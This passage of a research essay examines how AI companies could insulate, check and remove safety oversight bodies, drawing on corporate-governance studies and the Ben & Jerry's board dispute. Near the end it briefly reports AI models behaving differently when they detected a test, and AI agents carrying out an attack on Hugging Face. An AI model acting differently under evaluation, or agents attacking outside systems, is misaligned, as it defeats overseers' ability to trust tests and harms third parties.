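Outside evaluators bring skills that a small staff may lack, but it matters who hires them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely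 to pass a factory that was over the limit, and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

METR's criticisms of two risk reports show that an evaluator can contradict the company that gives it access, but it still needs the company's permission to return. If Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's SSC appointed the evaluator under a contract that guaranteed access, managers could not respond to an unwelcome finding by inviting a different evaluator next time.

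Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements. He observes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders did. An internal audit function is one way to use that knowledge. Its staff work inside the company, test whether other departments follow the rules, and report to the board as well as to management. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, uncovered $3.8 billion of misclassified costs. The finance chief, who had directed the fraud, asked her to delay her work, but she took it to the board's audit committee.

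Matthew Ege (2015) found that American companies with more competent and independent internal auditors had less misconduct by managers. This is only modest evidence that good auditors reduce misconduct, because honest managers may be more willing to pay for them. AI safety also has fewer settled rules than accounting, so an auditor can check whether staff ran a required test more easily than whether it was the right test.

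At Anthropic, internal auditors could report to the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan and Christopher Liddell, both elected by the trust. Neither is an AI specialist, so they too would need technical help.

Staff can also take a concern directly to the overseer. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. Of the employees who were publicly named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

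A California law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff who assess the most serious risks when they report a danger. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law does not mention outside trustees, so Anthropic's trust would need its own right to see the reports. Staff impressions also need checking. Brinsa reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast.

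### When distance becomes ignorance

Some of these remedies would push an oversight body further from the company, which could leave it less informed. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied what happened after new American rules forced many companies to add outside directors. They judged how easily outsiders could learn about a business by signs such as how closely analysts' forecasts agreed. Company performance improved where information was easy to get and worsened where it was hard to get.

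A leading AI company surely belongs in the second group. Its most important facts are secret and change from month to month, and the people who produced them may disagree about what they mean. Although the study measured financial performance, and a safety body doesn't have to run the business, a body that cannot follow the evidence may still halt harmless models as well as approve dangerous ones.

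Social ties to management can also help. Breno Schmidt (2015) found that when boards had social ties to the chief executive, investors reacted better to acquisitions where the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse to those where monitoring mattered more. The second result is more relevant to a safety body, because its main job is monitoring.

People with the expertise to oversee an AI company also tend to be close to the people they would oversee. Hwang and Kim count a shared academic discipline as a tie, and nearly everyone qualified to judge a dangerous model shares one with the people who built it. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, which is part of why he can question its engineers closely. Anthropic's trustees have fewer such ties, but also less technical knowledge of AI. A technical staff who answer only to the trustees would supply some of the missing expertise, but most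 plausible recruits would come from the same few companies and might hope to return.

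## What insulation costs: entrenchment and bad decisions that last

An oversight body with good members, its own staff and full access to the evidence can still make a bad decision, and the rules that help it stand by good decisions will also help it stand by that one. Insulation becomes entrenchment when it lets people keep power however badly they use it. Most research on entrenchment concerns managers and directors whom shareholders cannot easily replace. Ben & Jerry's is a rare example involving people who were protecting a mission.

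### Scoring companies by their defences

The best-known attempt to measure entrenchment is *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick. They looked at about 1,500 large American companies and gave each one a point for every provision it had from a list of 24 that weaken shareholders. The list included staggered boards, poison pills and golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. They called companies with five points or fewer "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships".

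From September 1990 to the end of 1999, an investor who bought shares in the democracies and bet against the dictatorships would have earned about 8.5% a year more than the risk could explain. The democracies also had higher profits, faster sales growth and fewer acquisitions.

Giving every provision one point is crude, because some hardly matter. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell reduced the list to six: staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes, limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, and two requirements for more than a simple majority, one for approving mergers and one for amending the charter. Companies with more of these six had lower market values relative to their assets. The other 18 provisions showed no clear association with value. Four of the six restrict how shareholders can use their votes, and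 an AI company might use similar rules to protect an oversight body.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang found in 2013 that the effect on returns was absent from 2000 to 2008, which they attributed to investors learning. In the 1990s, investors had not yet understood that entrenched companies would earn less, so poor results kept surprising them. Once they understood, they paid less for these shares from the start and then earned normal returns. Entrenched companies still had lower values and weaker operating results.

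Other researchers doubt that the original effect was real. In 2009 Shane Johnson, Theodore Moorman and Sorin Sorescu found no unusual returns when they compared companies with others in closely matched industries. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021), Jens Frankenreiter, Cathy Hwang, Yaron Nili and Eric Talley checked the 24-provision index against companies' charters and found an error rate of more than 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the index's link with returns.

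The link between entrenchment and lower company value has held up better, but it does not show that entrenchment lowers value. Companies that are already struggling have more reason to adopt defences, a problem that also affects the research on staggered boards and poison pills.

### What secure managers do with their security

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how protection from takeovers affected what happened inside companies. They used laws that about thirty American states passed in the 1980s and early 1990s. These laws made a hostile bidder wait several years before merging with its target, unless the target's board had approved. Each law protected companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same place whose parent companies had different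 protection, which ruled out local economic conditions as an explanation.

After a law passed, protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. The managers seemed to be avoiding difficult decisions rather than building empires. The manager in Pagano and Volpin's model similarly pays high wages to be left in peace.

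Members of a safety body might also want a quiet life. Halting a release would bring them months of argument with executives, staff and investors, while approving it would bring none. If secure directors behave like secure managers, insulation may produce too few halts rather than too many.

Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry challenged the method in 2018. Many companies already had strong defences when states passed these laws, courts had upheld the poison pill in 1985, and some companies had lobbied for the law that protected them. A law might therefore have added little protection, or have applied to companies that were already unusual. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined nine studies that relied on such laws and found that the conclusions changed substantially when they allowed for these complications. The quiet-life result is still plausible, but much less secure than its frequent citation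 suggests.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller tested whether competition limits the damage in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010). They added up the squares of companies' market shares in each industry, so a higher total meant less competition. After a state passed a takeover law, profitability fell at companies in concentrated industries and hardly changed in competitive ones. Wages and overheads also rose in the concentrated industries, which fits the quiet-life account. Karpoff and Wittry's objections apply to these findings too, because the study used the same laws.

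Fierce competition among leading AI companies may leave an entrenched board little room to waste money, but it is poor at correcting safety decisions. A company that halts a model loses customers whether or not the halt was wise, and one that releases a dangerous model gains customers until something goes wrong.

### Protection for work that takes years

Insulation can also help a company pursue work that outsiders cannot yet value. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian tested this in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (2018), using shareholder votes on proposals to remove takeover defences. A company where 51% of the votes favour removal is probably much like one where 49% do, but the first is more likely to drop the defence, so comparing companies just above and below 50% comes close to an experiment.

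Companies that kept more takeover defences later produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The effect was stronger where outsiders had trouble judging the business and where competition was intense, both of which are true of AI companies. Defences were associated with higher company value only where innovation was important.

Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Gine and Maria Guadalupe had used the same kind of close vote in *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), but their result was less favourable to defences. They estimated that adopting one proposal to strengthen shareholders' rights raised a company's value by 2.8%. Both findings can be right if defences cost the average company money but help a minority that depends on long research projects. Julian Atanassov's *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (2013) is harder to reconcile. He found that patenting declined after states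 passed takeover laws, but his study depends on the kind of law that Karpoff and Wittry criticised.

A safety halt, like a research project, has an immediate cost and a distant benefit that is hard to observe. A successful project eventually produces a patent or a product, but when a halt prevents an accident, even patient investors may never learn that the board was right.

### The directors Unilever could not dismiss

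Ben & Jerry's is a closer comparison, because its directors held secure seats to protect a mission against the company's owner. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and the company was attracting buyers. Unilever won by promising to preserve the social mission, and the 2000 merger agreement included that promise.

Fried and Reiter describe a board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and nine belonged to independent directors who chose their colleagues and successors. An independent director could be removed only if a majority of the independent directors requested it. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance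 and operations and appointed the chief executive, who directed the staff.

Ben & Jerry's independent board was meant to last. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that presents the independent directors' side, quotes a Unilever lawyer as saying of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

For about two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would harm the local economy and that Unilever gave way. According to the brief, the directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted a standard that excluded genetically modified ones. This period is some evidence that an insulated body can protect a mission without ruining its owner, though most of these accounts come from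 the directors.

### The decision on Israel and its consequences

In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, continued to sell there. Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the settlements would probably mean leaving Israel altogether.

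On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had added the words about staying in Israel against the board's wishes. The directors, who could refuse a licence but did not control the company's website, publicly disowned those words the same day.

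At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger and some shareholders sued. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days. Fried and Reiter count this fall and the chief executive's later departure among the costs of the dispute. But Unilever had also just published disappointing results as commodity prices rose, and its chief executive announced his retirement after a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Nobody has established how much of the loss came from the dispute.

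In June 2022, before the licence expired, Unilever settled with Zinger by making him the owner of the business in Israel and the territories, with the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement made permanent the sales that the directors had tried to end.

The directors sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights organisations, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose in consultation with the company. It also promised to later spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. Unilever then refused to fund the first two organisations that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked payments and suppressed statements about Gaza.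 They later added claims that it had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who cooperated with the board. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

### How the board lost its seats

Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. That month Ben & Jerry's adopted a nine-year limit on directors' service that counted the years already served. The limit ruled out Mittal and two colleagues, Just Food reports. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the other independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The two who stayed had links to Magnum and Unilever.

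The former directors argued that this breached the merger agreement, because no majority of them had requested anyone's removal. Magnum's side called the term limit a lawful eligibility rule. Directors who are protected against removal evidently also need protection against new rules on who may serve.

On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, a right to sue on the company's behalf. He found that the agreement set out the directors' powers "exhaustively" and did not include a right to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The ruling covered their claims over appointing and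 removing directors (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). Disputes over payments and some governance matters continue, with Magnum as the main defendant.

Five days later, the company named three new independent directors and announced plans to replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In September, Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct and of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). By October, the founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

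The foundation had received about $5 million a year until Unilever cut off its funding in June 2025 in a dispute over an audit. In July 2026 Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). By 1 December the foundation was preparing to close by the end of the year. It blamed Magnum's funding cuts, but Magnum disputed that account. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) also reports that the brand's sales had grown by 9% so far in 2026 and that it takes in more than $1 billion a year. Customers do not seem to have punished the company for the removal of its board.

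### Too much as well as too little

Fried and Reiter draw a general argument from this case: members of a mission board are free to do too much, because nobody outside the group can replace them and no contract can reward them for serving humanity well. They agree that members can also do too little, which is what critics usually expect, since members have no financial reason to pursue the mission and founders, staff and investors all press them to put profit first.

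In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk", a board harms investors and also achieves the opposite of its mission. They think this happened at OpenAI too. Sam Altman's dismissal, which they attribute partly to safety concerns, nearly destroyed the investors' stake. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to start rival companies.

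Fried and Reiter also argue that board members' restraint today is weak evidence of how their successors will behave. The directors who took their seats at Ben & Jerry's in 2000 had served quietly on its board when it was a public company, and nobody then expected a fight over Israel. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon, but they expect the risk to grow as people and circumstances change. They are more confident about Anthropic, mainly because a large enough majority of shareholders could end its trust.

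Their evidence is thin. They find only three companies that combine outside investors with a self-appointed board whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and only two where investors had no way to end the arrangement. They exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey because the charities that control them need the profits. That is sensible, but it leaves two cases, both chosen after something had gone wrong. The Ben & Jerry's board had worked for about 21 years before its open breakdown, and OpenAI's non-profit had controlled a company with outside investors for about four. Two breakdowns in a combined total of about 25 years show that the risk is real, but not how common it is. Fried also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

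The claim about OpenAI depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing, which nobody can know. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, so he might well have left anyway. The investors' stake survived and became far more valuable. The public fight may also have made regulators more attentive when OpenAI restructured two years later, and so indirectly helped to secure the safety committee's present powers. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", and they accept that the directors may have had other motives.

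Cause and effect are clearer at Ben & Jerry's, where the board's decision provoked a lawsuit and Unilever made the transfer to settle it. It is less clear whether the directors exceeded their powers. Fried and Reiter point out that the agreed priorities concerned matters like sustainability, philanthropy and genetically modified ingredients, and that the company's articles call its mission "nonpartisan". The directors reply that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on military spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. A mission this vague makes it hard to tell whether a board is doing its duty or pursuing its members' own causes. "Benefits all of humanity" is vaguer still, which is a reason to tie a safety body's powers to defined dangers.

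*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that the two-tier structure exposed the mission to a parent company nobody could check. Both readings fit the facts. The directors had enough power to start the fight but could not control the company's statements, prevent the transfer or, as it turned out, sue over most of what followed. Partial insulation can be worse than full insulation or none, because it leads a board into conflicts it will probably lose.

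### When a firmer halt is worth the risk

How much insulation is worth having depends on how often the body is right and how much its mistakes cost. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that a halt is right, B the benefit of a correct halt that stands, and C the cost of a wrong halt that stands. If insulation raises the chance that a halt stands by d, its expected gain is

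d[pB − (1 − p)C]

This is positive only when

p > C / (B + C)

The amount of added protection, d, makes the gain or loss larger but does not affect the threshold.

| Assumption | How often the body must be right |
|---|---|
| A correct halt is worth ten times the cost of a wrong one (B = 10C) | More than about 9% of the time |
| The two are equal (B = C) | More than 50% |
| A wrong halt costs three times what a correct one is worth (C = 3B) | More than 75% |

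Much of the disagreement about insulation is about how dangerous the models are. People who think a halt might prevent a catastrophe will want to insulate even a body that is usually wrong, while people who think a halt would mainly delay new medicines, or hand the market to a less careful rival, will want to insulate only a body with an excellent record.

Rivals also affect B, the value of a correct halt. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without such boards will rush to take up whatever a more cautious company abandons. Suppose a correct halt would be worth 10C if no one else released a similar model, but nothing if a competitor soon did. If the chance of that is 80%, B falls to 2C and the threshold rises from 9% to 33%.

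The relevant p is also lower than the body's overall record suggests, because insulation matters only when someone tries to reverse a halt. Suppose a body orders ten halts and eight are right. Managers accept six of the correct ones because the danger is obvious, and fight the remaining four halts, two of which are right. The body is right 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when managers fight the halt.

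### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but insulation may make the body less careful. Members have a reason to prepare their decisions well if they know that anyone could overturn a weak one. Suppose B is 2 and C is 1, so the threshold is 33%. Without insulation, the body is right 60% of the time and 40% of its halts stand, so each halt is worth 0.4 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), or 0.32. With insulation, 90% of halts stand, but the body is less careful and is right only 40% of the time, so each halt is worth 0.9 × (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), or 0.18. Insulation has made the body's halts less valuable, even though the body is still above the 33% threshold.

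Job security could also have the opposite effect. Members who do not fear for their seats may admit a mistake more readily, or lift a halt without worrying about looking weak. We cannot tell from the studies of managers which effect is stronger, because they measure profits and patents, which would rarely reflect a safety body's mistakes.

A halt that fails can also do harm, as Ben & Jerry's shows. If each failed halt does harm D, the threshold falls to (C − D)/(B + C). With C at 3, B at 1 and D at 1, it drops from 75% to 50%. This favours stronger insulation for a body that will order halts anyway. But a body that feels secure may order more halts, and each extra one could start another expensive fight.

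The formula's largest omission is that it counts only halts, although a body can also wrongly allow a release. Secure seats protect members who do this as well as they protect members who order a halt. If four directors whom Anthropic's trust had elected approved a model that the founders considered dangerous, the rules that stop the founders from overturning a halt would also make it hard for them to replace those directors. Capture makes this more likely, since the members whom managers influence most are also the least likely to order a halt. A company could reduce the problem by, for instance, requiring a larger majority to lift a halt than to impose one, which would make halts harder to reverse without making it harder to remove members who approve too much.

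## Ways to overrule or remove the body

Someone outside an oversight body needs to be able to stop it if it keeps making bad decisions. A company can give the body an expiry date, make it publish its reasons, let outsiders sue, or let a large majority of shareholders abolish it. Managers and investors who object to a justified halt can also try to use any of these measures.

### The power to end Anthropic's trust

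A large enough majority of shareholders can end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and remove the directors it chose, even though the trustees choose their own successors and nobody can buy their special share. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Accounts published before the share offering put the threshold at 85% of the votes.

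The charter in force before the offering did not contain this power, so loops inferred that it had to be in the trust agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority was designed to grow over time, as experience with the trust accumulated and commitment became more important with the increasing power of the company's technology.

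Some way of ending the arrangement appears to have survived the offering. According to KSL, the October prospectus covers what happens if the trust's Class T stock goes away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It is less clear whether the threshold is still 85%, or whether the founders' Class F share counts towards it. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on what Anthropic's prospectus calls "matters submitted to stockholders generally", which might not include a vote to end the trust.

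### Who could save the trust

If ending the trust takes a fraction T of the votes, anyone with more than 1 − T can prevent it. At 85%, a holder needs just over 15%. Who has that much depends on which shares count:

| Shares that count | Who could save the trust at 85% |
|---|---|
| All stock, one vote per share | Any two of Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) and the founders (about 10%) |
| Class A only | The founders, or nearly, with about 15% |
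| Class A and the founders' Class F | The founders alone, or holders of just over 30% of Class A |

The founders own 10% of the company but about 15% of its Class A stock, because Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold Class N stock. Those three own about 33% of the company, and the remaining 67% is Class A.

The last row would change the balance of power most. Nobody could end the trust without the founders, because everyone else would have at most 49.9% of the votes. To end it themselves, the founders would need only another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, and they already hold some of those.

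The founders' plans to give away most of their stock may reduce these numbers less than one would expect. Rijo reports that two charities with Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei the irrevocable right to vote them.

Low turnout could also protect the trust. If the threshold is a percentage of all votes rather than votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the trust. Suppose Class F counts, the founders want to end the trust, and holders of 20% of the Class A shares do not vote. The founders would then need about 87% of the Class A votes cast. The drug company Eli Lilly has had this problem with a lower threshold, 80% of all shares. Since 2007 its board has repeatedly asked shareholders to abolish directors' staggered terms, and the proposals have fallen short.

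Ordinary investors might gain little from winning such a vote. If the trust's four seats passed to the general vote while Class F still existed, the founders would elect all seven directors. Investors angry about a halt that the founders supported would have removed the only body able to outvote the founders.

### Whether the power makes the trust too weak

Fried told Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's independent directors "could do whatever they wanted" because Unilever could not easily remove them. Fried and Reiter expect the power to end the trust to deter Anthropic's trustees from similar overreach, and they think any company that creates such a body should include the same power. They consider OpenAI's Foundation more dangerous to investors because no one holds an equivalent power over it.

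Critics of the trust worry that a few large investors could use this power whenever safety became expensive. An 85% threshold, with all stock counted, would make this difficult. Amazon and Google together hold 28%, which is more than enough to block a vote to end the trust but far too little to pass one. The high threshold also weakens Fried and Reiter's argument, because trustees have little reason to fear a vote that almost nobody could win.

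A high threshold works well when voters have different interests, because a proposal that 85% of them support is unlikely to serve just one group. But all shareholders lose money from a long halt, whether or not the model is dangerous. An 85% vote to end the trust would therefore show only that the halt was expensive. Large majorities can also form quickly under pressure, as one did among OpenAI's staff in 2023.

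The power also corrects only one kind of mistake. Shareholders have much more reason to remove trustees who halt too many releases than trustees who approve every profitable one. If trustees think about the vote, it will push them towards approval.

A company could keep the power to overrule or remove its oversight body but make that power harder to misuse. It could require two votes several months apart, so that a majority formed in a panic would have time to break up. It could also require the consent of someone with no financial interest in the outcome, such as a court or an attorney general. If shareholders could replace the trustees but not abolish the trust, a single dispute would not permanently leave the company without an oversight body.

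### Whether a safety body should expire

A sunset ends a special power after a set time or event. Research on sunsets mostly concerns founders with extra votes, and suggests that their control becomes less valuable as a company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of stock, from 1980 to 2015. On average, the dual-class companies had higher values relative to their assets when they listed, but this advantage faded over roughly six to nine years. Insiders' economic stakes also tended to shrink faster than their votes, so they bore less of the financial cost of their decisions.

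In a speech the same year, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose special votes expired with those whose votes lasted forever. Investors valued the two groups similarly soon after listing, but valued the companies with perpetual control substantially lower after seven or more years. The gap may partly reflect which founders choose an expiry date, since those who expect to run a company well have less to fear from one. The comparison also depends on a small group, because few companies had reached that age with their special votes intact.

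Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explain in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) why founders rarely give up control voluntarily. Suppose a founder owns a fraction β of the company, and ending his control would raise its value by G. He gains βG but loses P, the value to him of being in charge. He will give up control only if

βG > P

If a controlling founder owns 5% of a company and giving up control would raise its value by $500 million, he would gain $25 million. He will keep control if his salary, influence and prestige are worth more to him than that, even though the other shareholders miss out on $475 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel give the example of Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity. They propose that unequal votes should expire after a period such as ten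 or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that any fixed date for ending a founder's control is arbitrary, because nobody can know when a company lists how long that control will stay useful. They prefer sunsets triggered by events, such as the founder leaving or selling most of his shares.

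The trust's Class T shares in Anthropic have no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg, while the founders' Class F shares lapse once too few founders remain. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, states that the count includes the founders' successors. If the remaining founders can keep appointing successors, Class F could outlast all seven founders. A founder loses their place by leaving, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause.

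The argument for founder sunsets is that a founder's special insight probably fades, and it applies poorly to a safety body. The need for someone who can halt a release grows as models become more capable. The designers of Anthropic's trust assumed this when they set the trust to become harder to abolish over time.

A fixed expiry date would also help anyone who wanted to defeat a halt. If the body were due to expire in six months, managers could wait instead of fixing the problem, and staff could plan the release for the week after it expired. Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy, a renewal vote by unaffiliated shareholders, would give the decision to people who lose money from halts.

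The most sensible time to end a safety body would be when a law gives a public regulator the power to halt dangerous models. But someone would have to decide whether the regulator was good enough. A company's board might accept a weak regulator, while trustees might never accept any. A court could make the decision if the charter listed the specific powers the regulator must have, such as access to unreleased models and the right to forbid a release.

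A safety body should probably be permanent, with limits on how long its members serve. Members' technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they may grow closer to the managers the longer they stay. Zinner found in the final prospectus that Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew without limit. A single non-renewable term of five or six years would bring in new people, and trustees would not need their colleagues' votes to stay. The company would have to set the limit before any dispute, because a new limit can be used to remove people, as it was at Ben & Jerry's.

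### Who can take the company to court

Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to pursue its stated benefit, even if its directors ignored a danger to them. Section 367 of the Delaware Code gives that right only to shareholders. They need 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, but $2 million of shares is enough if it is listed, so listing made it far easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the offering, a 2% stake would have been worth $30 billion. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of it is worth about $17 billion on the campaigners' valuation of the Foundation's stake.

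A shareholder can use this right to sue over a halt as well as a reckless release. Neither suit is likely to succeed, but either can take up the directors' time and expose their internal messages. The law therefore lets investors, but not people a model might harm, put modest pressure on the directors.

Section 367 also seems to exclude Anthropic's trust. The trust's single Class T share is far less than 2% of the stock and has no claim on profits, so it would be unlikely to meet the $2 million test. If the directors disregarded the public benefit, the trustees could replace them but could not bring this kind of suit. OpenAI's Foundation owns enough stock to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

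Nobody outside Anthropic and its investors has a clear right to enforce the trust agreement. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The holding period keeps out a raider who buys shares just to attack the trust. But the terms leave enforcement to the people the trust is supposed to check, and they would have little reason to complain about trustees who did nothing.

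### What attorneys general can do

If the controlling body is a charity, a state attorney general can fill some of this gap by asking a court to stop the charity from giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose, or to remove directors who breach their duties. This authority gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware their influence over OpenAI's restructuring.

Attorneys general are usually elected, and they respond to voters. In July 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and uses the profits to run a school for poor children, tried to sell the company. Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained a court order against the sale, and the trustees dropped the plan. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) found that Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the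 planned sale and fell to $65 after it collapsed. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

The attorney general may have been right to protect the town, but he overruled trustees who thought they were serving the school. Local pressure affected a body that no shareholder or employee could remove. An AI company that is a large employer and taxpayer could find similar allies if its foundation ordered a long halt.

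According to the Los Angeles Times, California also sued OpenAI directly on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a suit does not depend on the state's authority over charities, so a state could bring a similar one against a company with no foundation.

The suit comes after the harm, and a court may take years to decide it. But the prospect of a suit could help an oversight body before a release, because a committee that wants to halt a model can warn investors that releasing it may bring a large damages claim. Investors have a financial reason to take that warning seriously. Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. Managers who expect a court to read their internal reports may write fewer of them, which would leave the oversight body with less information.

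### Reasons, reports and evaluators

A duty to publish reasons is the least dangerous of these checks because it leaves the decision with the body. It also makes weak decisions embarrassing. Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the company does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it.

Anthropic goes further by promising a public report every year, a commitment Daniela Amodei makes in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In that report, the company assesses itself against five aims over about twelve pages, and the trust adds about two pages of commentary. The trustees can therefore regularly disagree in public. But a yearly report is too slow for a dispute over a release, and a few pages of commentary are a poor substitute for an account of what the trust decided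 and why.

Publication can also change how members behave. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after they learned this. It found evidence that they prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

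This suggests publishing in two stages. Within days of deciding on a halt, a safety body could announce it, along with the main reason and the conditions for lifting it. The body could release the votes and arguments some years later. Staff could then weigh the body's reason against their managers' warnings, which OpenAI's staff could not do in 2023, and individual members would not face an immediate campaign against them. Some evidence would have to stay secret for longer, because a detailed description of a dangerous ability could help people misuse it. The body should also have to explain decisions to approve a release despite serious warnings, because otherwise approving would take less work than halting.

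Publishing reasons is of limited use if they rest on bad information. Gadinis credits Anthropic with publishing an early safety policy and explaining why it held back a powerful model, but considers monitoring its weak point. In its prospectus, the company warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it does not monitor every use of them, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

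Gadinis looks to independent evaluators to close this gap. An evaluator could also help correct the oversight body by reporting that a halted model was safer than members believed. That would give opponents of the halt a legitimate way to end it, provided that managers did not choose the evaluator and that the evaluator published all its conclusions.

### Company rules and public law

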